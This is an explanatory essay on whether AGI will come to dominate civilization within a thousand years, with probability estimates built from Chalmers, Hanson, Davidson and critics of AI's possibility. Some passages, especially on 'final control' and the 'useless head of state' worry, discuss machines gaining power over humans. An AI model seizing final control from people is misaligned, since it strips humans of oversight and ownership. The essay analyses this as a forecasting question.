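# Will artificial general intelligence dominate civilization within a thousand years, and what would cheap intelligence change in the economy?

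## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. Two claims about its long-run consequences often go together. The dominance claim is that people will build AGI and it will come to run civilization within the next thousand years, whether or not it arrives soon. The cheap-intelligence claim is that thinking will then be so plentiful that it no longer limits the economy. On this view, firms will design products for a single user, and people and institutions will decide more rationally, because working out a question beforehand will cost almost nothing.

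The two claims are connected because software can be copied. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post by a blogger who usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term impact, contrasts AI with human labor. Businesses can always build more factories, but the supply of workers grows slowly if at all, and a skilled worker takes years to train. An AI system can be duplicated in seconds, and its owner can move it to a different job on demand. General machine intelligence should therefore lower the price of thinking, which should change what the economy can do. An economy that runs on machine thinking should then shift control toward the machines or their owners.

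Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. AGI might exist but cost more than the people it would replace. The economist Robin Hanson allows for this in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He expects the world economy to double every few months once human-level AI is "as cheap to rent as human workers", but only if the economy is open. Intelligence might also be cheap while output is still limited by a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits output however much of the other inputs one adds, such as electricity or building permits. Or machines might do nearly everything while people still make the final decisions.

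### AGI, transformative AI and three kinds of dominance

Definitions of AGI differ on borderline cases. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The editors who questioned Hanson asked for a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain, which is stricter because falling short in one domain would disqualify it. "Nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can do" allows a few gaps and doesn't include physical work, so a machine that could do all of a surveyor's calculations but couldn't walk across a field would still qualify.

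It does not require consciousness either. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behavior, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. That seems right for questions about work and power.

Some people doubt that AGI has a definable threshold. Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk from July 2026, calls it a continuum rather than a discrete point. This is a good objection to predictions that name a year, but a much weaker one to a claim about the next thousand years, because two people who place the crossing thirty years apart still agree that it happened.

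Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a high bar. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* counts only three basic modes of production in human history. AGI is defined by its ability and transformative AI by its effect, so either can exist without the other. A government could lock the only AGI in a laboratory, where it would transform nothing. Transformation might also happen without AGI. Second Thoughts imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and doubling their numbers every year, then every six months, until there are ten trillion in 2075. A reader pointed out in a comment that this doesn't strictly require AGI. The robots have to build robots and correct their own errors, and they might manage that without adapting and generalizing as well as people do.

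"Dominate" causes more trouble than either term, because people use it for different things and slide between them. Machines could dominate:

- *work*, by doing most of the economy's work;
- *decisions*, by making most of the consequential ones, such as where a company builds or whom a bank lends to;
- *final control*, by having the last say over resources, so that humans could not take those resources back.

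One can accept that machines will dominate work and decisions and still be quite unsure who will have final control. A speaker in a podcast that Robert Wilbin posted worries about humans ending up as a "useless head of state" of a giant machine economy that they don't understand. In that world, machines do the work and make the decisions. Humans still legally own things, but whether they have final control depends on whether the machines, and everyone else involved in running things, keep respecting that ownership. The speaker thinks they might, since keeping humans alive would be very cheap, but wouldn't count on it.

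### Why a thousand years is a different question from 2030

Most current debate about AGI is about the near term. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opens by saying that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. Anyone disputing that claim has to discuss how fast models are improving and how much more money and hardware is available to improve them. The speed of progress is mostly irrelevant to a claim about the next thousand years.

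Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a constant hazard rate of 1%, meaning a 1% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived yet. The chance of AGI within four years is then about 4%, and the chance within a thousand years is above 99.99%. If progress is half as fast, so that the hazard rate is 0.5%, the four-year chance falls to about 2%, but the thousand-year chance is still 99.3%. Misjudging the pace of progress by a factor of two therefore matters much more for a forecast about 2030 than for one about 3026.

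Then add a small yearly chance that something ends the effort for good. If AGI arrives at rate *a* and the permanent obstacle arrives at rate *b*, the chance that AGI comes first, within *T* years, is

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*T*)).

If *b* is 0.1% a year, the thousand-year chance falls to 91% in the fast case and 83% in the slow one, while the four-year chance falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Giving a 10% chance to the view that no machine could ever do this work also affects the long-run figure more, lowering it by about ten percentage points and the four-year figure by less than half a point.

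So the thousand-year question depends on whether AGI is possible, whether civilization collapses and never recovers, and whether some authority imposes a lasting ban on the work. Temporary delays hardly matter. A war that set chipmaking back by a century would ruin any forecast for 2030, but it would still leave nine hundred years to try again.

Hanson similarly argues in *When Is “Soon”?*, a reply to Chalmers, that "soon" means little without a process to compare it with. A cancer that will kill "soon" matters because it may kill before a cure is found or before the patient's children grow up. On that view, whether a thousand years is long or short depends here on how long bans hold and how long civilizations take to recover.

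The deadline is so distant that nobody alive can check the claim and no missed date can refute it. Chalmers defended his own move from decades to centuries as conservative but still close enough to be interesting. A millennium makes the prediction even less interesting. The claim would still be false if AGI is impossible, if something lasting gets in the way, or if AGI arrives and people stay in charge.

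### Who has made the long-run claim

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the reasoning in a 1965 article that Chalmers quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected it by 2000. That date has passed, but his argument about what would follow from the first such machine doesn't depend on when it is built.

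Chalmers restates Good's argument with a looser timetable. He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse). He argues that there will be AI "before long" (within centuries), mainly because it should be possible to emulate a brain. AI+ will follow "soon after" (within decades), and AI++ soon after that. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

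All of this holds "absent defeaters". For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that would stop superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion close to a tautology. His conclusion is still conditional, though. He says that reasoning about AI can't rule the defeaters out and that their likelihood would have to be judged on other grounds. The dominance claim has no such condition, so anyone who holds it has to judge how likely the defeaters are.

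In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik puts the chance that humans produce at least human-level AI within some 300 years at "maybe ~75%". This estimate also assumes no major disaster, such as a global nuclear war or a sustained collapse of the world economy, and it covers only whether such AI is built. He gives no probability for what happens afterwards, but he is more confident about it. If technological progress continues, it seems to him nearly inevitable that digital intelligence will outcompete biological humans, as one species outcompetes another.

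Robin Hanson is the most useful case because he has long doubted that human-level AI will come soon, but does not doubt that AI will eventually dominate. In his answer to the magazine's question, his median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150. In a March 2023 post, *AI risk, again*, he expected a transition to an economy dominated by AI "sometime in the next few centuries", if past trends continue. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone much more worried than he is, quotes the passage. More recently he has come to fear a longer wait. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he expects present civilization to peak and decline first, perhaps through several cycles of rise and fall. He still thinks that the world he described in his book *The Age of Em*, one of whole brain emulations (computer models of particular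 human brains, detailed enough to behave as those brains do), will eventually come, and that new forms end up dominating old ones, as farmers did foragers.

Hanson's "eventually" could mean more than a thousand years. In the same interview he measures setbacks against a million years. A dark age of twelve centuries is minor on that scale, but it would make the thousand-year claim false. His confidence that AGI will eventually dominate therefore only partly supports the claim that it will do so within a thousand years. His recent pessimism about the next few centuries counts against that claim, though it might matter less to him.

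### Two factors

The dominance claim splits into two chances that one can argue about separately:

P(AGI dominates) = P(AGI arrives before anything permanently prevents it) × P(AGI then dominates, given that it arrived)

"Permanently" means for the rest of the thousand years, and AGI must also become dominant within that period. The equation is exact because AGI cannot dominate without arriving. Someone who gives arrival a probability of 90%, and dominance given arrival 70%, must give the whole claim 63%. The product cannot be larger than the smaller factor, so someone who thinks humans would probably stay in charge after AGI arrives must also think AGI dominance is unlikely, however sure they are that AGI will arrive.

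The probability that AGI arrives is the same whichever kind of dominance one has in mind, but the probability of dominance once it arrives depends on the kind. A person might think AGI is 90% likely to arrive and that, if it does, machines are 90% likely to end up doing most of the work and 40% likely to end up with final control. The overall probabilities are then 81% and 36%. Much of the disagreement about whether AI will "take over" may arise only because people have different kinds of dominance in mind.

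The published statements can't be used directly. Tomasik's 75% is an estimate of the arrival factor, but it assumes that none of the disasters happen. To correct for this, one has to multiply it by the chance of avoiding them, then add the chance that AGI arrives after a recovery. The estimate also covers only 300 of the thousand years.

We also cannot estimate the factors separately. Hanson worries most about a stable world system that is competent enough to enforce strong rules everywhere and inclined to use them to block further growth. If such a system forbids AGI, it lowers the chance of arrival. If it permits AGI under tight control, AGI still arrives, but the chance of machine control falls. We should therefore estimate the dominance factor only for worlds where AGI got built, which may have weaker governments or fiercer competition than average.

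Like the dominance claim, the cheap-intelligence claim depends on artificial general intelligence arriving. It also requires the price of machine thinking to fall far below the price of human thinking. Its consequences are mostly a matter of degree. It can be true even if the dominance claim is false, as long as cheap machine intelligence remains a tool and people keep deciding what to use it for.

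According to Second Thoughts, the AI systems of 2025 could converse knowledgeably on any subject and outperform elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions. They were still less adaptable than people, though they were approaching the threshold. One reader reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had turned a batch of handwritten family documents into random letters, while Gemini 3, a later Google model, transcribed them accurately enough to be useful. To that reader, this seemed to be a gain in ability rather than adaptability, because retraining by the user would not have helped and the only option was to wait for a newer model. AI has advanced quickly since then, so these descriptions are best read as a minimum for what systems can do in late 2026. Cowen, speaking that July, expected people to spend "quite a long time" rebuilding all human institutions around the technology. He compared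 the process to the ship of Theseus, where one can debate when it becomes a new ship.

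## Whether human-level machine intelligence is possible

There are two ways people might be unable to build AGI. Perhaps no artificial system could do the intellectual work of a human being. Or perhaps one could, but people would never manage to make it, just as nobody would find a long random password by searching for a thousand years, even though anyone could type it. Chalmers gives two arguments that AI is possible, and both are stronger against the first worry than the second.

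### Emulating a brain

His main argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate that machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Every organ other than the brain seems to be one. Someone who thinks the brain is an exception would have to believe that something nonphysical affects what it does, and that no engineer could create or imitate that nonphysical thing. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism (the view that consciousness is not physical) but sees little evidence for one this strong. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, since we know so little about the brain.

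The second premise is harder to defend. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. That shows only that emulation is possible in principle, because an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain might need more computers than anyone will ever own. Emulation becomes practical if most of the atomic detail doesn't affect behavior, so that a model of the cells and their connections is enough. Nobody knows yet how much detail one can leave out.

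Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and Mark Greaves object that a map of the brain wouldn't be enough. In a passage that appears in Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, they compare it to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not by itself let a programmer simulate flight. They think people must first understand how cognition works, and that this understanding won't come at an exponential pace. They are right that a static map is too little, because emulation would also require data on how each type of cell responds to its inputs and how connections change with experience. But researchers could know how the parts behave without having a theory of the whole. Chalmers, replying to his critics in 2012, suggested that brute-force emulation might come first and the theory later, once researchers could experiment on the emulation. Allen and Greaves also made their forecast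 only for this century, predicting that people at its end would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

In the same reply, Chalmers estimated that researchers would probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they put the end of the work around 2300. If every stage took three times as long, the work would finish around 2876, which is still within the thousand years.

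The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might behave exactly like a person without having a mind, but AGI doesn't need a mind.

The argument supports the claim that people have the capacity to build human-level AI. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favorable. A lack of motive would be a defeater, which could stop people from building AI but would not show that AI is impossible.

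### Doing what evolution did

Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. If evolution could do that, people should be able to do it too, and much faster, because they can plan.

The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) criticized a talk by Chalmers on the subject for failing to distinguish natural selection, artificial selection and simulated evolution. The differences matter, because a simulated world might lack whatever made intelligence useful in the real one. But the argument requires only some process of variation and selection that produces an intelligent system, perhaps by a very different route from the one life took.

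Luck is a more serious problem. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom tried to answer this objection in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. *Introduction* (Awret 2012) summarizes their case. They combined evidence from convergent evolution, where similar abilities appear in separate lineages, with a principle of probability on which one's own existence favors hypotheses that imply many observers. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the principle favors that hypothesis.

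Octopuses are a good example of convergence, since their intelligence evolved separately from ours. This is evidence that the early steps toward human-level intelligence are easy, but octopuses never reached that level, so the luck might all have been needed for the last step. The principle about observers is also controversial. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to it, but he relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That seems right, because emulation starts from a finished brain and doesn't require the same luck again.

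### How much computation the brain does

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so human-level intelligence doesn't need much energy. The amount of computation it needs is harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is, for example, one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

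Carlsmith relied most on estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. These suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, but gave this method less weight because it is unclear what those parts do and how closely they resemble the rest of the brain.

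Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's twenty watts can therefore power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more of them than that. Carlsmith didn't consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he thought the computation needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed the limit.

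Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, because he is a philosopher by training and suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him favored low estimates.

In 2020 Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost around $1 billion. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is outdated by 2026, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI systems use. A single H100 therefore reaches Carlsmith's central figure, but it draws up to 700 watts, thirty-five times as much power as a brain. The higher power use makes machine thought more expensive but doesn't make it impossible. A hundred thousand H100s can in theory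 reach 10²⁰ operations a second, and the largest data centers of 2026 are several times more powerful than that.

These comparisons leave out a lot, including memory and training. A processor is useless while it waits for data, and memory is often the limiting resource. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 used about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

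Someone also has to find the right software. Rationally Speaking argued against Chalmers in 2009 that machines already had plenty of speed but weren't intelligent, so speed could not be the problem. Chalmers agreed that software was the bigger bottleneck. The hardware figures therefore can't show that anyone will build AGI, but they make it hard to argue that the brain computes too much for machines to match.

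### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic if it can express basic arithmetic and a machine could check its proofs. He showed how to construct, for any such system, a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". The sentence is true, but the system can't prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can see that the sentence is true, while a machine following the system's rules can't prove it. He concluded that, since the same argument applies to any machine, no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a version of the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

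The usual reply is that Lucas's human knows the sentence is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may have good reason to think a small, familiar system is consistent, but a system that reproduced everything a human mathematician can do would be enormous, and she would have no way of checking it. She might not even be consistent herself. She can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove that as well.

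Chalmers has another reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about algorithms. His argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. If, as Penrose thinks, the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits unusual physics, engineers could build a device that does the same. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who contributed to the symposium, objected that ordinary computers can never create a system more powerful than themselves in this sense. Chalmers answered that this holds only for a computer confined to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. He argued that a computer able to observe and manipulate noncomputational processes in nature might direct the assembly of a system that used them.

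It is also unclear why Gödel sentences should matter for AGI, since a machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence could still draft contracts and design bridges.

### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled people don't follow rules. To respond to a situation, a good driver relies on long practice, a body, and a life among other people that makes some things matter and others not. No list of facts and instructions would capture this skill, because the driver couldn't write most of it down.

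This was a good criticism of the AI of the time, when programmers tried to write intelligence out as rules for manipulating symbols, but it is weaker against machines in general. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allows the brain to be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple units, none of which stands for a fact or a rule. The leading AI systems of 2026 are networks of roughly that kind. They get their skills from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from rules that programmers write. Dreyfus's argument about rules therefore mostly doesn't apply to them.

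The part about bodies might still apply. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, argued in the symposium that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers can put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the body and environment along with the brain. Either would cost more, but neither looks impossible. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield went further and, on Awret's account, denied both that the brain is computational and that anyone could emulate it. Chalmers answered that he had never equated intelligence with information processing, and that an emulated brain should have whatever understanding a brain has. His answer counters the objection that emulation would leave understanding out, but not Greenfield's claim that emulation is impossible, which needs its own evidence.

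### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more general case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body together, that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics, they say, gives us no adequate models of such systems. Since a computer can run only what someone can express mathematically, they conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

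The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had raised a similar worry. Each brain is unique and constantly changing, he told IEEE Spectrum, and the same stimulus never produces the same signal twice.

If all of this is true of brains, nobody can predict exactly what a particular brain will do next, but AGI doesn't require that. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Lisbon ninety days from now, but it can generate ninety days of plausible weather. An artificial mind likewise has to behave like a competent person, without matching any particular person moment by moment. Edelman's observation supports the possibility of AGI, because if a brain never responds in exactly the same way twice and its owner stays intelligent, intelligence must survive a good deal of variation in the details.

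People also don't always need a model of a thing before they can make it. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of anything, and engineers trained language models without a mathematical theory of language. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that machines would not master human language. They could say that fluent conversation falls short of mastery, but their claim looked much more plausible in the summer of 2022 than it does now.

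Complexity might still keep people from emulating a brain any time soon, as Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, argued in the symposium. Chalmers answered him with the three-century timetable.

### Whether machines can learn to be like us from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a newer argument. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a program for it exists. But they argue that the difficulty is finding that program, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

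They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. She has ideal conditions. She can sample error-free pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it, from a distribution *D*. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Her program *A* can be no longer than some limit *K*. She succeeds if, with more than negligible probability, she finds a program for which

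Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *B*ₛ is the set of those a human might display in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the score a program would get by picking behaviors at random. The program only has to beat this score by a small margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

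They prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time needed outgrows every polynomial in *n*. Like other results of its kind, the proof assumes that NP-hard problems, a large class of apparently difficult ones, have no efficient solution. It uses an artificial puzzle about predicting a 0 or a 1 from a string of digits. The solver can sample examples and is told that one of two things is true: either some efficient program below a certain size predicts the answer perfectly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it several times on examples from the puzzle, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best result. If that result was noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would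 exist, and if not, it wouldn't. Her method would therefore quickly tell apart the two cases that Hirahara showed to be intractable, so she can't have one.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behavior even approximately. If their theorem did apply to real AI research, a thousand years wouldn't help much, since the computation required would grow too fast for better hardware to keep up.

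But the proof doesn't seem to apply. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that it requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work on *every* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A real system has to learn only the distribution of human behavior, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. If "human behavior" in the proof were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to classify them, even though machines learned to do that years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

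Guerzhoy also notes that real learning methods have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, convolutional networks do well on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Such a method can work very well on the data people care about even if it fails on arbitrary data.

Defenders of the theorem could say that humans can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behavior includes patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and if the data include the steps they write down, the learning problem may become easier. Some human outputs are unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but a human colleague couldn't predict that message either, and no employer would ask them to.

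Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe, because almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, so a program that picked its answers at random would almost never produce something a person might say, whereas language models do it all the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out other routes to AGI. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, while someone emulating a brain could look inside it. And AGI needs to do human work well, which often means *not* behaving as a typical human would.

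Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like cognition. He shows only that nobody has proved they can't.

### What a skeptic would have to believe

Some of Chalmers's critics doubt his conclusion without doubting that AI is possible. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Chalmers counts as a mild skeptic, uses Bostrom's simulation argument. He argues that if superintelligent machines are likely, simulated people probably far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated, and our creators are likely to destroy us before we build something that threatens them. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics, in which case we would pose little danger to them. Either way, Prinz's argument depends on superintelligent machines being possible. Prinz also worries that disease, environmental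 destruction or weapons will wipe us out first, but that is only a reason to doubt that we will survive long enough to build such machines.

Someone who puts the thousand-year probability at 20%, purely because AGI may be impossible, must be 80% sure that every route fails. Lucas's argument is about algorithms, Dreyfus's is mainly about explicit rules, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about learning from samples of behavior. To be that confident, a skeptic needs grounds that also rule out emulation, artificial evolution, machines that use unfamiliar physics, and methods that nobody will think of for another five hundred years.

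There seem to be two possible reasons why human-level machine intelligence might be impossible. The brain might depend on something nonphysical that no one can reproduce, or it might be entirely physical but present some practical obstacle that a thousand years of work can't overcome. Either view has to allow for the fact that people already create human-level intelligence by having children, and did so long before they knew what a neuron was. The skeptic must therefore think that engineers can never copy or imitate what happens when a brain grows, or replace it with another method.

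The second candidate is more plausible. Every approach to AI has proved harder than its pioneers expected, as Chalmers admits, quoting the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God". But "harder than expected" is a long way from "beyond anyone for a thousand years". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay critical of people who look forward to machines replacing humanity, warns that calling the project impossible means betting that we know the limits of human ingenuity. It adds that the enthusiasts are speculating too. That justifies giving impossibility some probability, but not 80%.

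## How likely it is to arrive within a thousand years

We know that people could build AGI, but not how long they will take. Since it has never been built, we have to start with a method for estimating the probability of events that have never happened, then adjust for what is known about AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised such a method, and Davidson (2021) adapted it to AGI for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*.

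### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three sunrises this gives 4/5, whereas dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is absurd after so few days. Laplace's formula is equivalent to adding two days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without, before dividing.

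We can apply this to AGI by counting each year of research as an attempt. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there have been about seventy attempts and, on the usual view, no success. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in the next year.

Davidson mainly objects that the rule is far too optimistic at the start. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Because the rule always gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, the ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt lasts, falling to 83% if each takes two years and rising to 99% if each takes a month.

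He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before any evidence from it. Suppose she starts as if she had seen one success and *m* failures. Her first-trial probability is 1/(*m* + 1). After *t* real years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (*m* + *t*)/(*m* + *t* + 1), the chance of failing the year after that is (*m* + *t* + 1)/(*m* + *t* + 2), and so on. When she multiplies these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of no AGI in the next *n* years is therefore

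(*m* + *t*) / (*m* + *t* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 1. With *t* = 70 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of no AGI is 71/1,071, or about 7%, so the chance of arrival is 93%. Other starting points give lower figures:

| First-trial probability | Year by which a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance | Chance of arrival in the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1957 | 93% |
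| 1/100 | 2055 | 86% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 73% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 48% |
| 1/3,000 | 4955 | 25% |

On this method, the chance that AGI arrives in the next thousand years falls below one half only if the first-trial probability is below about 1/930. A probability that low implies that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected the work to take more than nine centuries.

Davidson used precedents to narrow the choice of first-trial probability. He listed eleven major goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate gave AGI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also considered notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Finally, he assumed that two inventions had transformed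 work and society, and inferred that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak, but he settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central estimate of 1/300.

A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* said the same reasoning should apply to mind reading or to medicine that keeps people alive indefinitely. Davidson agreed, and had already capped the first-trial probability because of this worry, since the method would otherwise predict too many revolutionary inventions per decade. Over a thousand years, it seems more reasonable to expect most feasible technologies that people seriously pursue to arrive.

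The central figure of 73% is lower than a constant hazard rate would give, because we don't know the rate and each year without AGI is evidence that it is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI next year is now 1/370. If we knew that the rate would stay at 1/370, the thousand-year chance would be 93%. Since we don't, a forecaster who imagines five more centuries without AGI must also imagine giving it a much lower chance of arriving in the sixth.

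How quickly a forecaster becomes pessimistic is also a matter of judgment. Davidson also considered one who holds her starting view less firmly, as if she had seen half a success instead of a whole one. This barely changes his estimate for 2036 but lowers the thousand-year estimate from 73% to 58%.

If AGI might be impossible, someone who starts out less optimistic about it can end up more optimistic after a long run of failures. In a reply on the forum, Davidson imagined someone who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and puts the rest on Laplace's rule. The rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success, which makes a long run of failures very surprising if AGI is possible, so by 2020 her probability of impossibility has risen to 92%. If she starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, it rises only to 29%. Davidson's own central estimate starts with a 10%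 probability of impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300. By 2026 the probability of impossibility has grown to about 12%, and the chance that AGI arrives within a thousand years is about 64%.

A commenter on a repost of Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated summary of Davidson's report, called the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 only changes the estimate from 73% to 75%, but the first-trial probability matters more, and nobody can measure it.

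### More researchers and better machines

These figures count each year as one attempt, regardless of how many people work on AI that year. Davidson therefore also tried counting research effort, defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and estimated from published papers that AI was growing by about 11% a year. Attempts were therefore coming about two and a half times as fast as usual, which raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

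Over a thousand years, the same assumption can make AGI much less likely, because the number of AI researchers can't keep growing by 4.3% a year. After a thousand years, it would be about 10¹⁸ times as large. If the number instead stayed at its present level, total effort would grow only about a hundredfold, as much as it would in about 110 years of 4.3% annual growth. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI arriving within the thousand years would then fall to about 19%.

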